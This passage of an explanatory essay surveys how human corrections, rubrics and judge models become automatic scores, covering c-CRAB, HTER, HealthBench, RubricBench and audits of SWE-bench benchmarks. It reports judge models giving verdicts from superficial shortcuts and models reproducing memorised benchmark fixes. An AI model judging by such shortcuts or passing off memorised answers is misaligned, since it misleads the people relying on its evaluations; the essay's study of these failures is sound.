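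Jha and colleagues compared both classifiers with two human annotators. The classifier for requests matched the annotators' final labels in 87 of 100 cases. They call this human-level reliability because the annotators had agreed with each other in 85% of cases before discussing them. But agreement between annotators isn't directly comparable to agreement with the final labels, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must match the final label. If discussion changed only the disputed labels, the annotators matched the final labels about 92.5% of the time on average, which is better than the classifier. For test relevance, the same calculation gives 85% for the annotators, and the classifier reached 86%. This supports the claim for that classifier, although the sample was only 50 pairs.

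The resulting benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks. Five models, all now superseded, solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them. The top three were within about one percentage point of each other, less than the variation between runs. The tasks come from tens of thousands of merged changes. The filters favour clear requests that an assistant had already helped to complete, so the solve rates are probably higher than they would be on everything developers ask for.

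### From a review comment to a test

Many faults never lead to an issue, because a reviewer catches them before the code is merged. The reviewer's comment is an explanation, and the programmer's revision in response is the correction. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, use both to build c-CRAB, a benchmark for automatic code-review tools. They construct it in four steps:

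1. They start with 1,313 human comments on 671 pull requests. Two of the authors labelled 100 comments as suitable or unsuitable for testing, and the team refined a prompt until GPT-5.2 reproduced those labels precisely enough. GPT-5.2 then sorted the rest, dropping questions, thanks and vague remarks. This left 595 comments.
2. They install each project as it was at the time, so that tests can run on it.
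3. GPT-5.2 reads the comment and the code before and after the revision, and writes a test that must fail on the earlier code and pass on the later code. If it doesn't, GPT-5.2 sees the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in all. This produced tests for 481 comments.
4. A coding agent, Claude Code, revises the earlier code by following the human comment, without seeing the test. Zhang and colleagues keep the test only if the revised code passes it. This left 234 tests from 184 pull requests.

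A review tool comments on the original code, and the same coding agent revises the code by following those comments. The tool's score is the share of tests the revised code passes.

One example shows why c-CRAB uses tests instead of comparing the tool's comments with the human ones. A library for building chatbots had a function for checking keyboard layouts, which should be lists of rows. The function looked up the first button in the first row before checking that the row was a list, so the input `[1]` would crash it. A human reviewer and the tool Codex both pointed this out, in different words. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity of their comments was 0 by BLEU and 7 by ROUGE. A comparison of embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, gave 55. The coding agent followed Codex's comment, and its revised code passed the c-CRAB test, which checks that `check_keyboard_type([1])`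 returns `False`.

| Review tool | Comments per pull request | Passed, tests that run the code (42) | Passed, tests that inspect its text (192) | Passed, all tests (234) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together, the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests, or about 41%. Even so, two annotators who read 92 of the tools' comments judged 84% of them useful. The tools mostly raised different issues from the human reviewers, commenting more on unusual inputs and less on design and documentation. Tools lost no points for extra comments, which probably helped Claude Code because it made four times as many as Codex.

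Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with a human score of 100%, which is that high because the fourth step discarded every test that the agent failed when it followed the human comment. Before that step, the human comments would have scored about 49% (234 of 481), even with several attempts allowed.

### What the c-CRAB tests measure

The keyboard test runs the code and accepts any implementation that behaves correctly. Only 42 of the 234 tests work this way. The other 192 inspect the source text for a particular pattern or name. Claude Code, PR-Agent and Codex each passed 16 of the 42 tests that run the code, so Claude Code's lead over the other two comes entirely from the tests that inspect text.

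Such tests can reject a different fix for the same problem, as the paper's second example shows. A programmer had stored a list of column names in a `CharField`, a type of database field, with a limit of 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no limit, saying that three names of 60 characters would fill the space. Claude Code also objected to the limit, but suggested either raising it to 400, as in a similar field, or documenting it. The test checks for `TextField` in the source code, so the version with the higher limit failed.

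Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength, because the test captured exactly what the reviewer wanted, whereas a judge model treated the two reviews as raising the same concern. I think a review benchmark should measure whether the tool found the fault, and the judge seems to have been right about that. Whether 400 characters is enough depends on how long the names get, which a search for one word can't determine. The test would also reject a version that refuses over-long names with a clear message. The reviewer's reason was doubtful too, because in the line as the paper prints it, the limit applies to each name separately, so three names of 60 characters would have fitted.

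To check the tests, two authors compared 50 of them with the original comments and agreed in 84% of cases. The paper takes this as evidence that the tests are faithful, although the figure measures how often the two authors agreed with each other. They disagreed about tests that covered only part of a comment or fitted one implementation too closely.

The score also depends on the coding agent. A good comment gets no credit if the agent misunderstands it, and the agent might fix a fault that the review never mentioned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their fourth step removes tasks that are too hard for the agent. That step doesn't show how often the agent would pass without a review.

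In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) score code review tools without a coding agent. They trace fixes in SWE-bench back to the pull request that introduced the bug, have a tool review that pull request, and use judge models to decide whether any comment identifies the bug. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. This method measures detection more directly, but it again relies on judges that can be wrong. The one judge they checked against people agreed with the majority of three developers on 72% of 60 comments. A tool also gets no credit for detection if it finds a different, equally real bug.

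### Counting edits to a text

Ordinary prose has no tests to run, so researchers have long counted the changes instead. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Researchers in machine translation were already counting editors' keystrokes in the 1990s. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined the measure that became standard:

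TER = number of edits / average number of words in the reference translations

Moving a run of words also counts as one edit. In the paper's example, the reference reads "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The system wrote "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Turning the system's sentence into the reference takes one move, two substitutions and one insertion. That is four edits for a 13-word reference, so TER is 4/13, or 31%, even though the system's sentence is fluent and lacks only the word "American".

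A person edits the system's own output as little as possible until it is fluent and has the right meaning. The number of edits needed to reach this version gives the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER). On 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems, the average rate was 49.6% against four independent references and 33.5% against the edited versions. About a third of the edits counted against the independent references were therefore unnecessary.

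Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, repeated the test on nine language pairs. HTER's correlation with human ratings was between 0.54 and 0.78, compared with 0.04 to 0.51 for TER with an ordinary reference. Graham and colleagues objected that Snover and colleagues had coached their editors to keep TER low, which favoured TER over other measures. Without coaching, BLEU did at least as well as TER when both used the edited versions. The benefit seems to come from editing the output itself much more than from the counting formula.

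That benefit doesn't carry over to new outputs. An edited version is a fair reference only for the sentence someone edited, and each edit took the annotators three to seven minutes. Because HTER requires a person to edit every new output, it is not an evaluator in the sense used here. Scoring against a stored reference doesn't require a person for each output, but it penalises valid alternatives.

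### When fewer edits do not mean fewer errors

Hospitals now use edit counts to judge drafts of medical notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, measures the share of a note that the physician kept, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of word edits to the length of the final note. A draft that the physician doesn't proofread would therefore get a perfect score even if it contained errors.

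Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested what such numbers don't measure. Junior doctors had three minutes to improve each of two summaries of a patient's hospital stay, one written by physicians and one by software using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They changed 31.5% of the software's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior doctors, who didn't know which was which, then found the edited software version more complete but more prone to fabrication. It contained more fabricated or wrong statements than the physicians' version in 26% of comparisons and fewer in 9.5%. The software's text had been edited less, but errors remained in it. *For the record* (2026), a review of similar tools, adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the editor has to notice what is missing.

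Edit counts also treat trivial and serious changes alike. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages. Most changes concerned clinical facts, such as tests, symptoms and medication, and far fewer wording or style. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg". In another, a clinician shortened "right arm" to "R arm". The dose change counts as two word edits and the abbreviation as one, although only the dose change could harm a patient.

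### Learning what the editor wants

Newer methods infer the reason for an edit, since the same reason can apply to texts that nobody has edited. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) have a language model describe the preference that would explain each edit, such as "bullet points". For a new document, their method finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. Over 200 summaries and 200 emails, its drafts needed the least editing of the methods they compared. But GPT-4 simulated the user, with a fixed preference for each type of document, and a real person is unlikely to be so consistent.

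A description of this kind can also become a rubric. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) infers one from the comments experts leave in the margins of drafts. A language model uses the rubric to predict an expert's comments, and the method revises the rubric where the predictions differ from the real comments. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) tests whether models can predict a user's next request for changes. It breaks the real request into single required changes, and a judge model marks whether the prediction satisfies, contradicts or omits each one. Unlike an edit count, this distinguishes a missed change from a change in the wrong direction.

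The alternative is to train a model on the edits directly. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) treats experts' edits as preference pairs and trains a reward model for writing quality on them. On its benchmark, existing language models and reward models were close to guessing. Misra and colleagues show when such pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model. Let q(y′ | y) be the chance that a user edits text y into y′, and let π*(y) be the chance that an ideal model writes y. They assume that

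q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y)

so that edits lead towards better text more often than away from it. It follows that

P(y′ is the corrected version) = σ((c(y) − c(y′)) / β)

where c is the amount of editing a text can be expected to receive and β is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with less expected editing meaning a higher score. The hospital results show the danger, because text whose errors escape busy editors would score well.

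Each of the three training signals has a weakness. For example, the user may have stopped editing early, so the corrected text can be better than the original but still a poor example to imitate. Misra and colleagues therefore train several models on different signals and choose between them by how much users edit their outputs during use. This approach beat any single signal on the tasks from Gao and colleagues, again with simulated users.

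### One right answer among many

An evaluator must recognise every right answer, but a correction shows only one. It doesn't show which of its features other right answers must share, so somebody has to decide. If the test for the bill-splitting function requires the exact error message, it rejects good fixes. If it checks only the case of zero people, it accepts a function that splits a bill of 90 among −3 people and returns −30.

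A good solution can fail a test written for the merged version because it organises the code differently. Passing the tests is therefore not strictly necessary for a solution to be correct, although Jha and colleagues call it a necessary but not sufficient sign of correctness. Tests of behaviour carry less of this risk than searches for a particular word, but they still rely on the programmer to anticipate what other solutions will look like.

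A sensible precaution is to try each new test on a correct solution written by someone who has seen neither the test nor the original fix. The last step of c-CRAB comes close to this because the coding agent writes its own fix from the human comment alone. That step threw out 247 of the 481 tests. Some of those tests may have been too narrow, and in other cases the agent's fix was probably wrong. A person would have to read the rejected fixes to tell which.

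## How do explanations become a score?

Developers either ask experts to write criteria that a judge model can apply, or collect free-form comments and have a language model extract criteria from them. Expert criteria are precise but slow to write. Comments are easy to collect because users and reviewers make them anyway, but they are often vague and cover only what the commenter noticed.

### Criteria written by physicians

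Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published the HealthBench benchmark in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. (CoVal does something similar for questions about values, with criteria from members of the public.) Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe things a good answer must not contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench to test the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, and gives two examples. An answer gains 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it advises a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. The questions used in that paper had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria were negative.

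A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

score = sum of the points of all criteria met / sum of all positive points

Suppose a parent asks whether a child with a cold needs antibiotics, and the rubric combines the real criterion about viruses with three invented ones:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | Yes |
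| Lists warning signs that need a doctor | +5 | Yes |
| Asks how old the child is | +3 | No |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics | −8 | Yes |

The answer scores (7 + 5 − 8) / (7 + 5 + 3) = 4/15, or 27%. Without the advice about leftover antibiotics, it would score 80%.

An answer can earn enough points for completeness to offset the points it loses for dangerous advice. If the answer also asked the child's age, it would score 7/15, or 47%, with the dangerous advice still in it. A safe one-line answer that met only the first criterion would get the same score. Anyone who uses such a score to decide whether a system is safe should look at the negative criteria separately, as Agnoli and colleagues did. Google's summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall. Where a rubric named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. Errors that the physicians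 did not foresee have no criterion, so they aren't counted and don't lower the score.

### The grading model changes the score

HealthBench's original judge model is GPT-4.1. To compare it with physicians, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether answers met certain criteria. Agreement is measured with macro-F1, which is the average of one score for "met" and one for "not met". Each score accounts for both missed and mistaken verdicts, and 1 is a perfect match. On a sample of 3,000 cases, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 among the physicians themselves. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with the physicians at least as much as they agreed with each other, although physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion that other physicians had written.

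Reaching the ceiling doesn't settle the score, however. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, used a different judge model, Gemma-4-31B, to grade medical language models. It also agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672). Yet it gave OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b a clearly higher score than GPT-4.1 had:

| Judge model | All conversations | Hard subset | General criteria only |
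|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

The last two judges graded the same set of answers. GPT-4.1 graded an earlier set that OpenAI had generated at the same low reasoning effort. The different answers can't explain much of the gap, because OpenAI's own score at high effort was only 57.6.

The table also suggests why agreement with physicians did not predict the scores. The physicians' verdicts cover only 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on these criteria but more lenient on those written for single conversations, which the physicians' verdicts do not cover. No constant correction can align the two judges, so Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compare models only under the same judge and do not compare their results with published ones.

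Rubrics don't remove the advantage of long answers either, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. Extra medical training raised the score of one model, Apertus-70B, from 39.4 to 49.3, but its average answer also grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. OpenAI's code includes a correction that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. This correction reduced the gain from 10 points to 4.6, and it turned a gain into a loss for two of the six models in the study. Some of the extra length was presumably useful, so the corrected gain may be too low, just as style corrections on leaderboards can remove credit for real quality.

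### From loose comments to criteria

Most people who comment on a model's work have no rubric in mind. Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLibra*, extract criteria from such comments about agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as booking a trip on a website. In one case, a user praised an agent for a consistent travel plan but complained that it froze near the end. AutoLibra handles the comment in four steps:

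1. GPT-4o splits it into aspects. Each aspect consists of a behaviour in the record of the agent's actions, what the person said about it, and a plus or minus sign. This comment yields a positive aspect for the plan and a negative one for the freeze.
2. Another model, o3-mini, groups the aspects of all the comments by behaviour. Another user's remark that an agent had written and run a script quickly belongs with the complaint about freezing, because both concern responsiveness. Each group becomes a metric, with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
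3. A judge model rates every run of the agent on every metric as +1, −1 or not applicable. An agent's score on a metric is the share of +1 among the runs rated +1 or −1. With 30 runs rated +1, 10 rated −1 and 60 not applicable, it is 75%.
4. GPT-4o matches the judge's ratings with the aspects of the original comments. A match requires the same behaviour and the same sign.

The metrics do the same job as rubric criteria, except that they apply to all tasks of one kind instead of a single question. The fourth step gives two measures of their quality:

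coverage = aspects with a matching rating / all aspects

redundancy = ratings without a matching aspect / all ratings of +1 or −1

AutoLibra generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics. It keeps those with coverage within one percentage point of the best, picks the set with the least redundancy, and repeats the search around that number of metrics. The best coverage ranged from 60% for simulated social conversations to 88% for two sets of web tasks. Coverage was less than 5% lower on comments not used to build the metrics.

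Coverage is more informative than redundancy, because high redundancy can come from short comments as well as from superfluous metrics. For example, if a comment mentions two aspects and they match two of the judge's five ratings, coverage is 100% and redundancy is 60%. The three unmatched ratings may all be correct, as the person may just not have mentioned those behaviours.

For three of the steps, Zhu and colleagues had people check 40 results from each of five datasets. On average, the reviewers marked 95% of the split comments, 92% of the judge's ratings and 90% of the matches as fully correct. The researchers did not have the grouping checked, because that would have meant sorting more than 400 aspects by hand. The evidence for that step is therefore indirect.

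A larger limitation is that only one dataset, with 197 runs, has comments from real users. For all the others, five of the authors wrote the comments, with instructions to name specific behaviours and avoid general remarks. Ordinary users write less helpful comments, so 88% coverage may be hard to reach with them. The authors also saw the web tasks only as text. An earlier analysis by experts had traced a quarter of the failures on one set of web tasks to misread images, and AutoLibra found no metric for these. It did split the experts' broad category "navigation stuck" into four categories that are more useful, including recovery from errors and repeated actions.

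### Rubrics written by people and by models

If a language model can turn comments into criteria, it might also write criteria from the task alone, with no human feedback. This would be far cheaper than paying physicians. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested the idea on 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets. For each task, two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most tasks ended up with four to six criteria. Judge models then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one. These are the percentages of pairs in which their choice matched the human preference:

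| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own to human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because of how the pairs were selected. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. They also kept tasks with several requirements or with reasoning errors that a correct conclusion can hide. A judge that favors long, tidy answers will fail on such pairs. The low baselines therefore show how judges perform when appearance is misleading, and are a poor guide to their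 accuracy on ordinary pairs.

The gap between the rubrics is more informative, since both columns use the same pairs. More computation didn't close it. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 of its own rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. With just two human criteria per task, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%. The best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 54% of the human criteria.

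The criteria missing from model-written rubrics often concern whether the model should attempt the task as stated. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. A model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, and so favoured an answer that had assumed 3%. Some users would probably prefer a calculation with a stated assumption, so here too the human rubric reflects a matter of taste. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of rubric was largest on safety questions, where a good answer may be a refusal. With the same method and judge, accuracy was 25% with the model's own rubrics and 91% with human ones.

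### Learning criteria from preferences

Three months after RubricBench, Sun, Li and colleagues nearly closed the gap without any human rubrics (*Support Vector Rubrics*, 2026). They argue that a model asked to describe a good answer lists qualities most answers share, such as clarity, but it needs criteria that separate two similar answers. So their method, SVR, prompts a language model to identify what distinguishes a preferred answer from a rejected one. Merging duplicates leaves a bank of about 1,000 criteria.

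For each criterion i, a judge compares answers A and B and produces a number zᵢ. It is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise, plus or minus 0.25 for whichever answer the judge considers better on that criterion. The method combines these numbers into a margin:

F(x, A, B) = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, A, B)

Here wᵢ is the general importance of the criterion, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the task x. For example, suppose two versions of the bill-splitting function are compared on two criteria. When nobody pays, A returns a clear error and B crashes, so z is 1.25 for error handling. Both pass on variable names, but B's are slightly better, so z is −0.25. If the product of α and w is 2 for error handling and 1 for variable names, the margin is 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25 in favour of A.

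Training minimises −ln σ(F), which is the reward-model loss with the margin in place of the difference between two scores. The next step is to find pairs with a small or negative margin, called support pairs after the borderline cases that define a support vector machine, a type of classifier. For each pair, a language model writes another plausible but worse answer, and these hard cases are used to derive new criteria. The process runs for three rounds. To judge a new pair, the method selects six criteria from the bank based only on the task.

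With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% using the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% using human ones. The same bank scored between 77% and 82% with four other judge models. Human rubrics were clearly ahead only on safety, at 92.5% compared with 83.8%.

SVR still depends on people, though it learned from their choices instead of their explanations. It was trained on 36,591 human comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset that is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test data, but this can't remove any tastes or instructions the two sets of raters shared. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how HelpSteer3's raters choose.

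Results on three general reward-model benchmarks make this more plausible. The judge averaged 87.0% with no rubric, 87.2% with SVR, and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. On ordinary pairs, poor criteria lowered a strong judge's score, while good ones added almost nothing, perhaps partly because the baseline was already high.

SVR also did not reproduce the human criteria. SVR and the human rubrics gave different verdicts on 27% of the RubricBench pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one case, a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction. SVR rated a neat list of suggestions higher, whereas the human rubric required the revised text itself. A team that has both might use such disagreements to choose which pairs people should review.

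### Applying the criteria

Even with human-written rubrics, judges on RubricBench were wrong on at least 15% of pairs. Some pairs have no clear winner, but Zhang and colleagues also found judges misapplying correct criteria. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer lacked this but still chose it for its better explanation. Another task required a real American football quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge chose an answer with a fictional player because it met four of the five criteria. Weights like those in HealthBench could prevent the second error if the unmet requirement carries enough points.

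Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, measured such errors directly. They edited correct answers so that each violated known criteria, then asked judge models to name exactly the violated ones. On answers with a single violation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 27% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B 34%. The measure is harsh because one wrong verdict counts as a failure. A judge that is right 90% of the time on each of ten criteria, with independent errors, gets all ten right only 35% of the time. Telling the judge which broader topic each criterion belonged to raised the two models' success rates to 31% and 37%.

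They also studied how to write effective criteria. When they asked a model for criteria that separate good answers from bad and that different judges would apply alike, accuracy on RubricBench pairs rose only from 48.1% to 48.4%. Also testing candidate criteria on six sample answers of varying quality raised it to 49.9%, which is still no better than guessing. Such tests also need a check that the criteria fit the task. When Qian and colleagues selected criteria only by their results on the sample answers, 18% of the selected versions did not fit.

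The wording and order of a rubric can change scores even when its meaning stays the same. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) address this in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* with a method called RULERS. A language model converts the human rubric into a checklist once, and the judge uses that checklist for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and must cite evidence from the text. A program verifies the evidence where it can. For the bill-splitting function, the judge might have to quote the line that raises the error. The method then uses 200 texts with human scores to convert the judge's marks to the human scale, so that a judge that is too strict or too lenient gives about the same spread of scores as people do.

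The next table shows agreement with human scores when GPT-4o-mini is the judge. Agreement is measured with a version of Cohen's kappa in which being two grades off counts four times as much as being one grade off. The middle column shows the results of converting to the human scale without the checklist or the evidence.

| Task | Judge scores directly | Direct score, converted to the human scale | RULERS |
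|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Most of the improvement on essays comes from the checklist and the evidence, but the method has no clear advantage on summaries. For summaries, the difference between the last two columns is about the size of the standard error, and the converted direct score was ahead with only 100 human-scored examples. A simpler checklist method also did better on summaries when two Llama models were the judges. Essay graders work from detailed descriptions of each grade, whereas the people who rated these summaries gave an overall impression, which may be harder to break into checklist items.

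Hong and colleagues also reversed the order of the criteria and reworded them. Agreement with people stayed fairly stable for RULERS and shifted more for methods that give the judge the raw rubric each time. But any misreading of the original rubric stays in a fixed checklist, and the checklist can make judges agree with one another without agreeing with people. Someone who knows what the rubric is for should read the checklist before it is used to score thousands of texts.

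### Training judges on explanations

The methods so far leave the judge model unchanged. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) instead train small judges to write an explanation and then derive a rating from it. For summaries, a large model first writes a short comment on each one's accuracy, coherence and coverage. One small model learns to write such comments, and another learns to predict the human rating from the summary and the comments. Further training then rewards the small comment-writing model for comments that make the actual human rating more probable.

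Ghari and colleagues trained the judges on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news summaries. The judges' scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.43 with human ratings of accuracy. A model of the same size that predicted the rating directly reached 0.23, and the large model that had supplied the example comments reached 0.37. But the judges' advantage over direct prediction was much smaller (0.61 against 0.59) on ratings of how well people had provoked an assistant into giving harmful instructions.

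People gave only ratings, and models wrote all the explanatory comments. The comments helped with prediction, but this doesn't show that a person would give the same reasons. A judge model accepted 98% of the comments on summaries as useful, but it also accepted 68% after the researchers replaced parts of them with generic remarks, so its approval is weak evidence.

### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

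Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how well a judge model's reasons match people's. HelpSteer3's raters had to explain their choices between two answers, and GPT-5 split these explanations into single, specific reasons. The judge compares the same two answers and lists its five main reasons before its verdict. Another model then matches the two lists one to one, so that a single vague reason can't count several times. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

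In one example, answers A and B were advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human rater preferred B and made four points. A never named the game, used hashtags and broke the limit, while B left out the required idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B. The o3 model made three of the rater's four points. The o3-mini model made none of them, and instead praised B's emoji, clear labels and heading "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would give both models full marks for this pair. Over the whole test, the two had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

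The smaller model used shortcuts that often lead to the right choice but could fail on an answer that contains a false claim to be within the limit. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", though that term usually refers to a model that hides its real goals, which did not happen here.

Training on verdicts alone made the problem worse. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one rewarded for matching the human verdict and the other for matching both the verdict and the reasons. Rationale consistency started at 0.25, then fell to 0.21 with verdicts alone and rose to 0.37 with both. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other grew from 18% to 62% with verdicts alone, but fell almost to zero with both. The model trained on both was also more accurate on JudgeBench, at 82.0% against 75.7%. Rewarding the reasons without the verdict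 failed because the model's verdicts stopped following from its reasons.

These results are a good reason to ask raters to write down why they chose an answer, and to keep what they write. This takes little extra effort when raters already have to think about the choice, and the explanations can later be used to train or test a judge.

The best models scored only about 0.4, but a score of 1 isn't a realistic expectation, because a second person would also give partly different reasons. The limit of five reasons also makes a perfect match impossible when the human list has six or seven. A judge might find a real fault that the rater missed and get no credit for it. And a matching list doesn't prove that those reasons produced the verdict, since a model can choose first and justify the choice afterwards. One way to test this is to change the answer. If a judge lists being too long as a reason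 for rejecting an advertisement, shortening the text should change its assessment.

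## How well do automatic scores for code match correct and acceptable code?

As the bill-splitting example showed, a test suite can reject correct code and accept wrong code. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks that AI companies have used to promote new models. Even a patch that passes perfect tests may not be acceptable, because a project's maintainers may refuse working code that is badly written.

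### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, in August 2024. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. It describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

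The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not mention. In 26, the tests checked functionality that the issue did not ask for. The other seven had various faults.

One task asks for type hints to be shown in the diagrams that a tool draws of Python code. The merged fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, so a working fix without such a function fails before any test runs. SWE-bench's filters were meant to remove tasks like this. In another task, the merged change repaired three faults in a mathematical function, but the issue describes only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

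The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI did not choose its 138 at random. Models tend to fail tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, so a sample of failed tasks contains a much higher share of faulty ones than the whole benchmark. If the rate did apply throughout, about 297 tasks would be nearly impossible and a model could hardly score much above 41%, yet the best one scored 80.9%. The 16% is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. A patch can pass the tests for those tasks, since o3 solved them, but the tests may still reject other correct patches or accept wrong ones.

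OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers, a problem known as contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. The model's written reasoning included a note that the web framework Django had probably added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for contamination elsewhere, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some fixes. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out one exact change, including its line numbers, when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the changed code.

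This shows that the models had memorized some answers, but not how much this raised their scores. As a rough guide, the 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the field's progress in the previous six months. Memorization may not explain all 31, since a model can sometimes infer an unstated detail from the surrounding code.

### From SWE-Bench Pro to its repair

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The tasks require larger code changes than those in SWE-bench, and each issue has written requirements added to it. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that the best models solved 23% of its tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%.

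In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of the new benchmark. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automatic filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews of these tasks then ran in parallel:

- Investigator agents opened each task's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
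- Five trained engineers reviewed each task and escalated their disagreements. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

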